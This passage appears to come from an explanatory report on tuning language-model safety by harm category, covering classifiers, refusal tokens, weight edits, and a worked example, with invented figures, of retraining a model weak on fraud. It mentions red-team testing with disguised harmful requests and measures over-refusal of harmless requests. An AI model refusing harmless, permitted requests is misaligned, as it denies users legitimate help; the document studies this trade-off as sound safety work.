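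It trained on 281,000 comparisons, 198,000 of them from this procedure, and about 643,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. On new comparisons from two sources, it picked the right order 78.2 and 64.8 per cent of the time, while Llama Guard 3, an ordinary safety classifier, scored 65.1 and 53.2 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The new comparisons came from the same procedure as the training data, and people agreed with the intended order in only 85 of 100 sampled pairs.

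The ranking applies only within a category, so it can put severed body parts above milder violence but can't compare violence with fraud. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one category's rule with a permissive one, the share of that category's violations that the reward model flagged fell by 70.8 points, while the share for other categories shifted by about 4. They then used the reward model to train language models to follow the policies of particular products, such as a game developer's. With one training method, the model trained for the game developer's policy scored higher on helpfulness than one trained with a plain Llama model as the judge (4.72 against 3.59) but lower on safety (0.80 against 0.87). They report no results by harm category for the trained language models.

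### Safeguards for a single category

Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of disguised biology and chemistry requests, and an external classifier that covers only biology misses 5 per cent of the harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent of the biology requests get through, while the chemistry requests still succeed 20 per cent of the time.

A classifier can do much worse when the rules differ from those it learned. Jiang and colleagues measured classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe answers a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.950 on a test of familiar kinds of harm but 0.131 on one with unfamiliar policies. That model covers many categories, so this isn't a test of a biology classifier.

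The other drawback is false alarms, because when harmful requests are rare, most of what even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless.

Refusal tokens let a developer adjust the main model's strictness without retraining it. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to begin each refusal with a special marker, using a different marker for each type of refusal. A developer can then set a separate probability threshold for each type. Only one of their five types was about safety, and the others included questions with missing information, so separate settings for biology and fraud remain untested. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits selected weights inside a model to make it refuse chosen kinds of request. It reports refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts by harm category, which makes it easier to see whether stronger refusals in a category also block harmless prompts.

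| Method | Tested by harm category? | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Extra examples | Yes, by leaving categories out | Shayegani and colleagues |
| More frequent sampling | No, on languages | Li and colleagues |
| Loss weights | No, on pictures and sentence pairs | Byrd and Lipton |
| Group DRO | No, on pictures and sentence pairs | Sagawa and colleagues |
| One limit on harm | Only with a single limit for all harms | Pandit and colleagues |
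| Penalty for unsafe answers | No, only safe against unsafe | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Different rewards for harmful and benign prompts | No, only harmful against benign | Chen and colleagues |
| Reward model trained on severity order | Reward model yes, trained language models no | Jiang and colleagues |
| Edits to selected weights | Yes | *C-ΔΘ* |
| External classifier | Yes, for biology | SecureBio |

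### Repairing a weak category

Suppose a developer suspects that its model is weak on fraud. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the category weights come from the earlier budget example: 1,000 for fraud, 8,000 for self-harm and 27,000 for biological weapons.

The developer first tests each category with 400 disguised harmful requests and 400 harmless ones that resemble them. It excludes answers that its policy allows and has people check a sample of the grades. The model answers 80 of the 400 harmful fraud requests, or 20 per cent, and most of those 80 involve fake investments.

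It then writes 600 new harmful requests, mostly about investments, in varied wording and attack styles. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, since such pairs improved recognition of harm in the study of political manipulation. It keeps the test requests out of training. Dai and colleagues worked similarly over three rounds of Safe RLHF, attacking the latest model, adding prompts that exposed new weaknesses and adjusting the mix before training again.

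To retrain the model, the developer combines the new pairs with all the old data and adds enough steps that the model practises the other categories as much as before. The developer also trains a control model for just as long, with ordinary examples in place of the new pairs, to separate the effect of the pairs from the effect of longer training.

Safety training can affect categories very unevenly, so the last step is to retest every category with fresh prompts. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning for safety. Resistance to attack rose substantially for harassment and misinformation but little or not at all in some other categories. In the trained model, the compute needed for an attack differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime.

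| Result | Control model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fraud requests answered | 19% | 8% |
| Harmless fraud-related requests refused | 3% | 6% |
| Harmful self-harm requests answered | 3% | 5% |
| Harmful biology requests answered | 2% | 2% |

Part of the update's improvement on fraud comes from extra caution. In the signal-detection calculation used earlier, a stricter threshold alone would have cut the failure rate from 19 to about 11 per cent, so better recognition of fraud accounts for only the remaining 3 points or so. With 1,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless fraud-related requests a month, the update prevents 110 harmful answers and causes 1,500 more wrongful refusals. That is worthwhile only if a harmful answer about fraud is at least 14 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

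With the category weights, the improvement on fraud prevents 110 units of expected harm a month, but the 2-point rise in self-harm failures adds 160 if it is real. With 400 requests per model, a rise of that size could easily be chance. The developer would need about 1,500 self-harm requests per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 3 to 5 per cent. If the larger test confirms the rise, the developer should keep the old model in service, add self-harm pairs to the mix and train again.
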